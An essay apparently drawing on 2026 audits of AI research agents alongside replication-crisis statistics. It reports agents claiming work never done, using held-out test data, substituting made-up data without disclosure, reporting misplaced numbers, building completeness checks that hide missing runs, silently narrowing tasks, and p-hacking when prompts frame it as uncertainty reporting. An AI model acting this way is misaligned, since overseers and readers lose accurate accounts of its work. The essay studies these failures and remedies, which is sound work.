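# Human research misconduct and the replication crisis as a guide to gaming by AI research agents

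## The replication crisis, research misconduct and AI research agents

Over roughly the past fifteen years, researchers have discovered that a large share of published scientific findings do not reappear when others repeat the work. This is known as the replication crisis. Researchers first noticed it in psychology and preclinical medicine and have since found it in economics, political science, sports science and other fields. Fraud accounts for part of it, but much of the rest comes from ordinary scientists who need publishable results and have many small ways of getting them. Researchers in metascience, which applies the methods of research to research itself, now measure the problem and test remedies.

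A research agent is an AI system that plans experiments, runs them, analyses the results and writes them up with little human help. Developers and users judge these agents largely by their output, much as journals and universities judge scientists. The long record of how people behave when judged this way may help predict how agents will behave, though how much it helps depends on why people behaved as they did.

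### Hypothesis tests, p-values and power

Suppose a hospital compares a new drug with an old one on 20 matched pairs of patients, and the new drug does better in 15 of them. A hypothesis test starts by assuming a null hypothesis, in this case that the two drugs are equally good, so each pair is like a fair coin toss. Twenty fair tosses split 15 to 5 or more unevenly about 4% of the time. This 4% is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the new drug is no better, which also depends on how promising the drug was before the trial. Most fields call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Statistical power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when the effect is real. If the new drug truly does better in 60% of pairs, a trial with 20 pairs has a power of about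 13%, and one with 200 pairs has a power of nearly 80%.

Low power hides real effects and also exaggerates those that reach significance. In the small trial, the new drug needs at least 15 wins out of 20, or 75%, to be significant. A drug that truly wins 60% of the time can reach 75% only with a lucky sample that exaggerates its benefit. If journals print only the significant trials, the printed effect will be too large even if nobody cheated, and an honest repetition will usually find a smaller one.

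### How often published findings hold up

Methodologists had complained about low statistical power in psychology since the 1960s, but little changed. Then the field had several embarrassments in the early 2010s. Daryl Bem, a social psychologist, published experiments that seemed to show extrasensory perception. Other researchers could not repeat the results, and Bem's colleagues were most unsettled that they used many of the same flawed procedures themselves. Two attempts also failed to reproduce a famous study by John Bargh, in which people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age.

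In cell biology, two industrial laboratories reported that they could reproduce only 11% and 25% of the landmark results they tried, but they gave no details of the studies, so nobody could tell why the rest had failed. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) aimed to produce a figure that others could inspect. Its 270 contributors repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals. They used the original materials where they could get them, asked the original authors to review each plan, and registered the plans publicly before collecting data. Significant results were reported in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20. The strength of the original evidence predicted success better than either team's experience did, which counts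 somewhat against the common complaint that replications fail because the replicators lack skill.

The largest recent effort is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its replication arm, reported in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues, 2026), re-tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. 49% of the papers replicated by the usual criterion of a statistically significant result in the original direction. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

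Some of the failures behind the 49% replication rate are probably real effects that are much smaller than first reported, so the rate does not show that half of social science is false. The replication samples were large enough to detect effects of the size first reported, but not necessarily the true effects. A true correlation of 0.10, tested on 545 observations (the median replication sample), comes out significant only about 65% of the time. Tyner and colleagues also re-tested only positive findings, so some shrinkage was bound to occur. Effects much smaller than reported are still a problem for anyone who relied on the original sizes. The replication rate also depends on how success is defined, and the thirteen criteria that Tyner and colleagues applied gave rates from 29% to 75%.

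Other recent projects have found similar or lower replication rates. *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* re-tested 35 hypotheses and found replication rates from 41% in India to 56% in the United States. *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* found a rate of 28%. In *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, 2026), 56 laboratories repeated common biomedical experiments. Of the 45 experiments with valid replications, between 20% and 44% replicated, depending on the criterion.

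All of these projects collected new data. Rechecking the original data takes less work. A finding is reproducible if the same analysis of the same data gives the same answer, robust if other reasonable analyses of those data support it, and replicable if new data support it. Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, tested the first two properties in 110 articles from leading journals. The paper has 376 authors, many of whom worked in small teams formed at one-day events called replication games. They computationally reproduced about 85% of the published results. When they changed the analysis in some defensible way, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction.

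These figures overstate the reliability of social science a little, because the journals in the sample all require authors to share data and code, and most employ an editor to enforce the rule. Results are worse where no such rule applies. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that researchers in another arm of SCORE could obtain data for only 24% of 600 papers. They tried to reproduce 143 papers and matched the published result precisely in 54% of them. Brodeur and colleagues also found that teams with more coding experience reported lower robustness, so a group made up entirely of experienced coders would probably have reported a figure below 72%.

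### Misconduct, questionable practices and honest error

A finding that fails to replicate may be the result of fraud, corner-cutting, a mistake or bad luck. Of these, official definitions of research misconduct cover only fraud. In the United States, research with public health funding is governed by the Department of Health and Human Services rule *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024). Its new requirements apply from January 2026, according to *The Final Rule on Research Misconduct Regulations*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The rule defines misconduct as fabrication (inventing data), falsification (altering or omitting data, or manipulating equipment, so that the record is inaccurate) or plagiarism. *Report on Research Compliance* (2024) quotes the rule as saying that misconduct "does not include honest error or differences of opinion".

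A finding of misconduct also requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The new rule defines all three terms, as another law firm, Foley & Lardner, explains in *Research Misconduct*. A person acts intentionally if they aim to carry out the act, knowingly if they are aware of the act, and recklessly if they are indifferent to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

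Questionable research practices are a wide range of acts between fraud and error that bias results but fall short of misconduct. In the drug trial, a doctor who invents five extra pairs of patients has fabricated data. One who mixes up two columns in a spreadsheet has made an honest error. Such errors are common; Brodeur and colleagues found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies they examined. A doctor who measures pain, recovery time and relapse, sees a difference only in pain, and reports only pain has used a questionable research practice, because the paper is misleading even though every number in it is accurate.

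That last doctor has engaged in p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives a significant result. P-hacking exploits the many defensible choices researchers have about which patients to exclude, which outcome to use and when to stop collecting data. Methodologists call these choices researcher degrees of freedom. If the paper says the trial was designed to test for pain relief, the doctor has also engaged in HARKing ("hypothesising after the results are known"), which means presenting an after-the-fact hypothesis as a prediction. The line between these practices and misconduct is not sharp. Dropping three inconvenient patients without saying so can be a judgement about data quality or falsification, and the difference may lie only in the doctor's reasons.

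Publication bias means that positive results are more likely than null results to be written up and published. It is a problem with the system more than with any one person. Its effects can be seen in published results. In a subsample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues estimated that about 90% of all reported claims were significant, a rate far too high to occur if researchers published everything they found. Brodeur and colleagues saw a jump in the number of published test statistics just past the significance threshold. The jump disappeared when independent teams re-analysed the same data.

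### What research agents do and what they are rewarded for

A typical research agent is a language model that can write and run code on a computer. Someone gives it a topic or a problem, and it proposes an idea, writes a program to test it, reads the output, decides what to try next, and repeats this until it has something to write up. Some agents do all of this unattended, while others handle one stage, such as re-analysing an existing dataset.

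AI research agents are rewarded for high-scoring work during training, and their output is selected again afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a program scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the model to produce more attempts like the high-scoring ones. The score may come from a benchmark (a standard test with fixed scoring) or from an automated reviewer's rating of a draft. After training, the software around an agent may generate fifty versions of an experiment and keep the best, and a user who wants a finished paper will tend to discard runs that produced nothing useful.

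This resembles a scientist's position in that the judge sees the product and very little of the process. Brodeur and colleagues describe a large information gap between authors and reviewers, who rarely look at data or code and may not know which choices in the analysis mattered. The Open Science Collaboration adds that the incentives for individual scientists favour novelty over replication. Under these conditions, the surest way to do well is to produce something that looks like a discovery. An agent whose reward comes from a reviewer's rating of its paper is in much the same position.

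AI researchers call the resulting failure specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated measure of success without achieving what the measure was meant to capture. For example, an agent that must raise a program's accuracy on a test might find the file with the answers and copy them, which raises the accuracy figure without improving the program. By this definition, p-hacking is specification gaming by people. The stated measure is a p-value below 0.05, which is meant to indicate a real effect. Audits have already found cases of specification gaming among research agents.

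Unlike human researchers, an AI agent has no salary, tenure case or professional rivals. It may still pick up the habits of people who do, because language models learn from published text, and published research consists overwhelmingly of positive results. Another difference is that the computer an agent works on can keep a run log, an automatic record of everything it executed and the results, which is more complete than any record a laboratory has had of what its scientists tried.

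### Three questions about each finding and remedy

Whether a lesson from human science carries over to agents turns on the answers to three questions.

Some explanations of bad science depend on human motives, such as ambition, fear of losing a job or love of a theory. Others require only that results be selected. If many teams test a useless drug and the journal prints the one significant trial, the literature is wrong even if every team behaved impeccably. Selection should have the same effect on research by AI agents. Explanations based on motives apply to agents only if training produces something that has the same effect as those motives.

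The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative found weaker replication results for experiments whose senior author published at a faster rate. Ambitious people may cut corners, or a system that rewards volume may select for quick methods regardless of anyone's intentions. As is often the case, the data fit either explanation, but only the second would give a direct reason to worry about AI agents.

Bad analysis can arise without ambition. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2026) describes, in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, asking the coding agent Claude Code to reproduce one of her own papers and then run a multiverse analysis, which means running every reasonable version of an analysis and reporting all the results. The agent did this quickly, but it summarised the outcome as the share of versions that were significant. Theorists warn against this summary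 because the versions are not random draws from anything, so the share has no clear meaning.

Preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the data, works partly because human studies are slow and expensive. Few people can afford to run one in secret, look at the answer and then register a matching plan. Reputation also matters, because colleagues may notice a broken promise and remember who broke it. An AI agent could run a cheap computational experiment two hundred times before registering anything, and it has no reputation to lose, although the person or company that submits the paper does. A holdout, meaning data kept aside during a search and used only to check its result, doesn't depend on expense or reputation because it works by keeping information from the searcher. It should restrain an agent as well as a person, provided the agent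 cannot get at the data.

An AI agent can try far more analyses than a doctoral student, which multiplies the chances of a false discovery, but agents also make checking research less work. Brodeur's teams spent an average of 13 working days on each article, and SCORE needed 865 researchers. Hullman thinks that a large replication project may soon be one graduate student's summer work. She also expects authors to build the automated checks into their own research process, since that will be the easiest way to pass them. Papers will improve if the checks measure the right things. Otherwise, authors and their agents could learn to game the checks instead.

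The balance will also differ by field. When an experiment is a computer program, the machine that produced a result can repeat it overnight. The Brazilian project had to exclude any experiment that would cost more than 5,000 reais (about $1,300) per replication, and the experiments it kept needed live rodents or cell cultures, which faster software does little to speed up.

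## What audits of research agents have found

A research agent leaves a run log, so outsiders can compare the paper it wrote with the work it did. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 135 papers by nine agents. The problems came from ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, who proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. To the scientists' knowledge, nobody had published any of these follow-ups, so the agents had no answers to copy. About half of the problems were exploratory and had no single score to maximize, such as finding how much noise an algorithm can tolerate.

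Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, internet access, a powerful computer and as much time as it wanted. When it stopped, the researchers restarted it up to five times and had it assess its own work. The instructions set out rules of conduct, including that every number in the paper must trace to an entry in the logs. An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, then graded each submission four times against two checklists, one for integrity and one for the scientist's own conditions.

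None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra passed that check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed. A paper failed if it broke a single rule, but those six agents would still have had no passing papers if following 90% of the rules had been enough. These rates may soon be out of date, since Claude Opus 5 passed on no papers and Opus 5.5 passed on 4.

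The table counts the papers with each kind of integrity failure. One paper can have several.

| Failure | Papers (of 135) | Closest human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 90 | A methods section written from the plan, not from what happened |
| Numbers contradict the recorded results | 85 | Copying errors, or falsification if deliberate |
| Claims of work never done | 68 | Fabrication, but with the disproof left in the files |
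| Held-out data used in development | 23 | Choosing an analysis after seeing the answer |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 | Overselling a result |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 | Making the rival method look worse than it is |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 | Fabrication |

Many of the mismatches are small. One paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs record 320. Another reported ten repetitions, but the agent had run nine. The failings that most worry critics of human science, such as flattering comparisons and doctored baselines, come lower in the table. They may also be harder for a judge to spot, because the judge has to work out what the agent tried but did not report.

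The 68 papers that claim work the agents never did have no good human counterpart. A scientist who invents an experiment has good reason to hide or forge the records. These agents left each paper next to logs that contradicted it, even though they had read instructions that the two had to agree. This looks more like carelessness than fraud, but the logs aren't enough to tell, because they record what an agent executed and not why its paper differs. A finding of misconduct against a person would depend on that reason.

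Lee and colleagues also read 64 of the runs themselves. In 58 of them, the agent judged its own work too leniently, accepting a narrow check as proof that the whole task was complete or ignoring evidence against its results. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script covered only one setting. It then built its completeness check from the script's own list, so the check reported 41 out of 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments were missing. In 34 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and reported the shortfall instead of fixing it. In 21, it reduced the scope of the task without permission.

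### Real numbers in the wrong place

It is tempting to call all this fabrication. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, checked a sample of the reported numbers by hand and found that most of the bad ones were real numbers in the wrong place. Of 211 reported results, 53 lacked proper support. For 47 of those, the number existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The other six had no source in the files, though an agent may have computed some of them without saving the result. (The sample deliberately over-represents numbers that an automated checker had already traced, so 53 in 211 is not an error rate. After correcting for this, the researchers put the misplaced share of unsupported numbers at 81%.)

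One agent reported a score of 0.9992 for its own method, but the baseline had achieved that score. Another reported that its method required 1.57 times as much computing, but 1.57 appears in its files only as a time in seconds. Searching the files for a reported number does not catch such errors, because the number is there. In the samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled, between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers passed this kind of search.

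Human researchers also commonly mix up numbers in spreadsheets. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite an automated check of roughly 250,000 p-values in psychology that found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. Innocent mix-ups should help and hurt the author's method about equally often. The hand labels record where each number came from but not whether the error made the agent's method look better, so we cannot use them to distinguish carelessness from bias.

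The same researchers had a different AI judge, Claude Opus 5.5, re-grade 30 of the papers. It passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge had passed 6. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents highest on integrity, followed by Anthropic's and then the open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. This agreement is some reassurance that the official judge did not favour its own model, which was also the best-scoring agent. But because the second judge was more lenient, the true number of failures could be well below 114, and neither study establishes which judge is closer to a human expert on integrity. Lee and colleagues compared their judge with the scientists and found that the two agreed on all 41 judgements about whether a paper had met its scientific goal, but this comparison did not cover whether the reporting was honest.

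### Picking the flattering result

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, designed four experiments to tempt agents into p-hacking or related practices, which *Into the Unknown* was not designed to do. They tested two older systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. The researchers invented a problem so that it would not be in either system's training data. In this problem, a program must learn a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes.

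One experiment tested whether the systems choose easy benchmarks. Each system had to pick 4 of 20 datasets, which differed in difficulty but had random names and appeared in random order. The only clue to difficulty was the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for easier ones. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest of five difficulty tiers 47% of the time when it could see those scores, and 18% when it could not. A human researcher who wants impressive figures also picks easy benchmarks. Agent Laboratory picked the first four datasets on the list in 82% of runs, and hiding the scores made little difference, so a preference for easy benchmarks does not explain its choices.

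To detect peeking at the test data, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A method that has learned the true rule perfectly will then score about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score suggests a problem. Neither The AI Scientist v2 nor Agent Laboratory peeked in any of its 20 runs. In four runs, however, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% because it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs, and its papers did not mention them. A person who did this knowingly would be falsifying the research record.

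The test of metric misuse offered two equally sensible measures of accuracy and corrupted the test labels so that one of them gave a worse score. A system that chose measures to make its results look good would report only the better score. Agent Laboratory instead followed the order in which the prompt listed them. When the shape-based measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which that measure gave the worse score. The AI Scientist v2 usually reported both, but in 16 of 40 runs it reported neither and chose its own measures instead.

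The clearest bias appeared when the systems chose which experiment to take forward. Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection step sets of five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate had the worst test score, and left the training and validation scores unchanged. Selection at this stage should not depend on test scores, so the choices should have stayed the same. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the lowest-ranked candidate before the reversal but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%.

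This is the machine-learning version of p-hacking. It requires only a selection step that has access to the test scores and favours high ones. Developers could remove this bias by hiding the scores from that step. Readers of the finished paper are unlikely to notice it. Luo and colleagues found that an AI auditor did far better with the logs and code than with the paper alone.

Newer models do much better on short tests of this kind. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested seven models from around the start of 2026 on tasks that included some very similar to the coloured-shape problems. No model looked at test data or reported only the favourable metrics, and only one run in 21 involved a badly skewed choice of benchmarks.

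Audits of longer projects are less encouraging. All nine agents in *Into the Unknown* used held-out data during development in at least one paper. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues' summary, Epoch AI's InnovationEval (2026) found that agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they knew. Most of the claimed improvement disappeared once the evaluators removed the selection that the task did not allow. Current agents seem to know the textbook rule against peeking, yet they still select on results when a long project gives them many chances.

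### Pressure from the person giving the task

Most of the 33 tasks in *SciIntegrity-Bench* test whether an agent will admit that it cannot do what the user asked. In one, the data file contains column headings but no data. Across 231 runs, Yang and colleagues counted 36 cases of outright misconduct, ranging from 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 12 for Kimi 2.5 Pro. They counted another 43 cases of unsound work, bringing the total to 34% of runs. That rate is a poor guide to ordinary research, because the researchers built every task as a trap. They also labelled the results themselves without measuring how well the labellers agreed.

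Their most useful experiment changed the instructions. The standard prompt forbade agents to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. On the three tasks with missing data, agents finished the report with made-up data in 36 of 63 runs under this prompt, and in 35 of 63 without the pressure. But the number of runs in which they concealed this fell from 13 to 2. Human researchers are also known to hide invented data from a boss who will not accept failure. Without that pressure, though, a scientist who received an empty file would ask for the right one rather than invent data and openly say so.

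Asher and colleagues (2026) tested p-hacking directly in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes the design. The two coding agents analysed data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. The prompts used two descriptions of the research and four levels of pressure for a significant result. The agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts, and the agents refused direct requests for significance as scientific misconduct. But when the prompt presented the search for significance as a way of reporting uncertainty, they searched systematically through alternative analyses. The estimates then grew most where the study design left the most room for choice.

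Human p-hackers also tend to think of what they do as thorough analysis. Unlike them, agents have no career incentive of their own, as *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) notes. But in Asher's experiment the user supplied one, and the agents resisted it only while it was obvious. Users with careers will often supply it too, and some will find wording that the agents don't resist.

Pressure can also push a model towards too much doubt. Balani and Panda gave a model summaries of results with instructions that ranged from neutral to extreme, and collected 480 responses. When they told it to be brutally critical, it wrongly cast doubt on a genuine effect in 29 of 30 responses, compared with none under the neutral instruction. The model was partly following instructions, since the prompt told it not to look for positive interpretations. The scoring also relied on another AI model. Still, anyone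 who asks an agent to review work harshly should expect it to find fault with sound work.

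## Probability theory: why trying many analyses produces false findings

The harm done by selecting on results depends largely on how many results there are to choose from.

Suppose a drug does nothing, and a researcher tests it on 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 0.05 threshold. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 36%. The researcher therefore has a 64% chance of at least one false positive, meaning a significant result where no effect exists. For k independent tests, the chance is

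1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

This comes to 23% for 5 tests, passes 50% at 14 and reaches 99.4% at 100.

Real analyses usually overlap, which lowers the chance of at least one false positive. Twenty copies of the same test give a 5% chance, the same as one test. If every pair of the 20 test statistics has a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 42%. Correlation doesn't change the average of one false positive in 20 tests, but the researcher more often gets none and occasionally gets several that seem to confirm one another.

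A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so at a threshold of 0.05, each of 20 tests needs a p-value below 0.0025. The correction works however the tests are correlated, but it requires knowing how many were run. For *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, Wallsten (2026) had Claude examine whether economics papers still thank their research assistants. Four of 20 research programmes showed a significant decline when tested alone, and one of these declines, in asset pricing, remained significant in a simultaneous test of all 20. Readers can judge the other three because Wallsten reports how many programmes Claude examined.

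### Four ordinary choices

More often, k grows through small decisions that nobody counts. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used simulations to measure the effect of four such decisions. They generated 15,000 random datasets with no real effect, starting from a design with two groups of 20 observations, and recorded how often at least one of the permitted analyses was significant.

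| What the researcher may choose | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Either of two outcomes correlated at 0.5, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three experimental conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| Outcomes and extra observations | 14.4% |
| Outcomes, extra observations and gender | 30.9% |
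| All four | 60.7% |

The four choices allow as many as 72 analyses in combination. By the formula above, about 18 independent tests would give the same 60.7% false-positive rate, so the 72 analyses overlap heavily. Even with a stricter threshold of 0.01, the four choices together still give a false-positive rate of 21.5%.

Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to support an impossible claim, that listening to a song makes people younger. They reported that among 20 students, those who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than those who heard an instrumental track (p = 0.040). The short report was accurate, but it omitted that the researchers had recruited 34 students, played some of them a third song, asked a dozen questions and checked the results after about every ten participants. The difference was significant only after they adjusted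 for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, the p-value was 0.33.

Simmons and colleagues attribute false positives to ambiguity combined with the desire for a significant result, which lets researchers convince themselves that the convenient choice was the right one. But their simulation does not model that desire and counts a success whenever any permitted analysis is significant, so an AI agent that selects results this way will have the same false-positive rate.

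Their remedy depends more on authors' concern for their careers. They want authors to list every outcome, condition and exclusion, so that anyone who hides one has to make a demonstrably false statement. They rejected Bonferroni-style corrections because nobody could say how many choices had contributed to a finding. An agent has no career to risk, but its run log can be used to count many of those choices.

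### How many positive findings are true

A false-positive rate of 61% does not mean that 61% of positive findings are false. That share also depends on statistical power and on how many of the tested hypotheses are true. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, combined the three. Let R be the prior odds, meaning the number of true hypotheses for every false one among those a field tests, and let α be the false-positive rate. The share of positive findings that are true is

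(power × R) / (power × R + α)

If a field tests 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, R is 1 to 10. With a power of 0.8 and an α of 0.05, researchers detect 80 of the true effects and get 50 false positives from the 1,000 false hypotheses, so about 62% of their positive findings are true. If they use all four choices from the simulation, the false-positive rate rises to about 0.6. Power also rises towards 1, because trying more analyses gives real effects more chances to reach significance. The field then reports about 100 true findings and 600 false ones, so about 14% are true.

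Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, gives a simpler form of the formula, in which a positive result multiplies the prior odds by power divided by α. In this example, a positive result multiplies the odds by 16 if the test was honest but only by about 1.7 if it was p-hacked, so a p-hacked result should hardly change a reader's mind.

The share of true findings can also fall without any p-hacking. Suppose ten teams each run one honest test of every hypothesis, and a finding is reported if any team gets a positive result. The false-positive rate is then 40%, and about 20% of the findings are true. The same problem arises when one user runs an agent ten times and keeps the run that found something.

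Prior odds matter just as much. If R falls from 1 to 10 to 1 to 100, only 14% of the findings from flawless single tests with a power of 0.8 are true, which is as bad as the p-hacked field. Scientists who must spend months on a test have reason to test only promising ideas. *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research* argues that routine analysis is now very inexpensive, while good taste in choosing questions remains scarce. Agents that test every idea they can generate will probably work at much lower prior odds than people do.

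To reach the conclusion in his title, that most published research findings are false, Ioannidis added a bias term to the formula. This term, u, is the share of would-be null results that researchers report as positive anyway. With any fixed u, even perfect tests cannot raise the share of positive findings that are true above R/(R + u), which is 50% if R and u are both 0.1. Goodman and Greenland (2007) replied that the proof is partly circular, because a model built this way prevents any study from providing strong evidence. Ioannidis (2007) answered that even without bias, the share is probably below 50% for most research other than large randomised trials. The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about the inputs, which they have to estimate. The model also treats every hypothesis as either true or false, an assumption that *Are most published research findings false in a continuous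 universe?* re-examines.

### How a single analysis can mislead

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken pointed out in *The garden of forking paths* (2013) that a researcher can have a multiple-testing problem after running only one test. For example, a doctor expects a drug to help some patients. She looks at the data, sees a difference among women and almost none among men, and tests the women. The result is significant, and she can think of a biological reason for it. She did not run many tests in search of a significant result, but if the men had shown the larger difference, she would have tested them instead and found a reason for that.

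If a drug does nothing and a researcher always tests whichever sex shows the stronger difference, her false-positive rate is 9.75%, the same as if she tested both and reported the better result. If she chooses from 20 subgroups instead, her single test has a false-positive rate of 64%. A p-value depends on the whole procedure, including what the researcher would have done with different data.

This weakens the case for run logs, because the doctor's log would show only one test. If an agent prints a table of averages before choosing its test, the log will show that it looked at the data, but not which tests it would have chosen had the averages been different.

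Agents allow a check that is hardly practical with people. An auditor can shuffle a dataset 1,000 times, destroying any real relationship each time, give each version to a fresh copy of an agent, and count how often the agent reports a discovery. That count includes the effect of choices the agent makes after seeing the data. *Phantom Evidence* warns that a control built inside a research pipeline shares the pipeline's selection rule and data leaks, and can miss their effects. The auditor therefore has to shuffle the data before the agent sees any of the real data.

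### When tests become cheap

Economists usually defend a result with robustness checks, which repeat the main analysis with different samples, controls or methods. Nic Fishman, a statistician at Harvard, and Gabriel Sekeres, an economist at Cornell, argued in a 2026 working paper that these checks were convincing partly because they took work. Sekeres sets out a simpler version of the argument in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*. The blogger dyb summarises the original model and its figures in *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*.

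In the model, a journal commits in advance to a rule for accepting papers. A researcher, who does not know whether her hypothesis is true, runs tests one at a time, each at a fixed cost. She stops when another test is no longer worth the cost, then submits whichever results help her case, and the editor cannot see the rest.

Suppose a journal requires five favourable checks, and each independent check of a false hypothesis has a 5% chance of being favourable. An author who can run ten tests has about 1 chance in 16,000 of finding five, while an author who can run 200 has a 97% chance. Their submitted tables would look the same, but the second author's would be nearly worthless as evidence. For the requirement to stay meaningful, the number of favourable checks has to grow in proportion to the number of tests an author can run. According to dyb, Fishman and Sekeres also prove that demanding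 smaller p-values works less well than demanding more checks, because authors respond by searching harder.

Fishman and Sekeres estimated how many checks a journal would now have to require. Their AI agent reproduced a paper's baseline analysis in 14 minutes, while the fastest human team in an earlier project had needed 40 hours, so they assumed that an analysis now takes 1/172 of the time it used to. They fitted the rest of the model to 5,793 analyses from about 100 economics papers. To hold the share of false findings at 5%, a journal that used to require 50 checks would now have to require 6,994. Dyb reports that they offer this figure to show that counting checks no longer makes sense, not as a proposed rule.

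The figure is shakier than its four digits suggest. The 14 minutes and 40 hours are times for whole reproductions, but the model needs the cost of one more test. An economist with working code could already run another regression in minutes, so that cost may have fallen by much less than 172 times. (Using the fastest human team pushes the estimate the other way.)

The model also treats the tests as nearly independent, with 100 tests equivalent to about 85 independent ones. Analyses of the same data often overlap far more. In the simulations by Simmons and colleagues, 72 analyses were equivalent to only about 18 independent ones. Sekeres acknowledges that reasonable analyses may be highly correlated and calls the independence assumption in his simpler version a failing. More overlap would make lucky passes harder to find, but the editor would also learn less from each extra check.

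The category of "null" papers is also odd because, by dyb's account, their test statistics centre on about 1.6. Roughly a third of their tests would then be significant, compared with 5% if there were no effect. These papers may contain small real effects or biases that got them published. The extreme results all count as true, although a large effect can also be an artefact.

The general conclusion is more reliable than the specific number. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) finds that when drafting takes less effort, editors are less able to separate strong researchers from weak ones by demanding more ambitious papers. Fourie (2026), in *Messy Research, Certification and the Monetization of Science*, argues similarly that a polished manuscript loses its value as a signal when AI can produce the polish. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) assumes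 that each further analysis is harder than the last, which limits the search. That assumption seems to fit a person, who runs out of time and plausible excuses, better than it fits an agent.

### Letting the editor choose the tests

An editor can avoid much of this escalation by choosing the checks. In Sekeres's proposal, the author and journal first agree on a list of reasonable tests. After the author submits, the editor picks some of them at random. The number of tests the author ran then matters little, because the author could not choose which ones the editor would see.

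If a randomly drawn test has a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 5%, a success multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by 16, and a failure divides them by almost five. A hypothesis that starts at odds of 1 to 10 has a 62% chance of being true after one success and, if the tests are independent, a 96% chance after two. Two random checks can therefore be more informative than a long table of checks chosen by the author. The draw must be unpredictable because an author who knows which tests are coming can prepare for them.

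Analysis that takes little effort helps here because outsiders can run the tests themselves. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) applied an automated workflow, including sensitivity analysis, to the data and code of 4,452 economics articles. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices.

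The hard part is deciding which tests belong on the list. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes automated checks of 579 reproduced findings from cancer studies, which flagged 55 as potentially fragile. Experts examined ten of these and found that nine did not show a consequential change under a defensible alternative analysis. A journal that relied on the automated flags alone could reject a lot of sound work. But an author who controls the list can include only tests that the result will pass.

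Random audits also leave authors free to search for a convenient hypothesis. Suppose a journal runs all 20 tests on its list and accepts a paper if at least five succeed. About one in 390 false hypotheses would pass. An agent that screens 1,000 false hypotheses before submitting has a 92% chance of finding at least one that will pass the journal's checks. Sekeres treats this as an unsolved problem. Preregistration would limit it, but only if the agent does not already have access to the data.

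### Counting an agent's analyses

This arithmetic does not depend on ambition or dishonesty, so it applies equally to AI agents and people. The two differ in how many analyses they try (k) and in whether anyone records that number.

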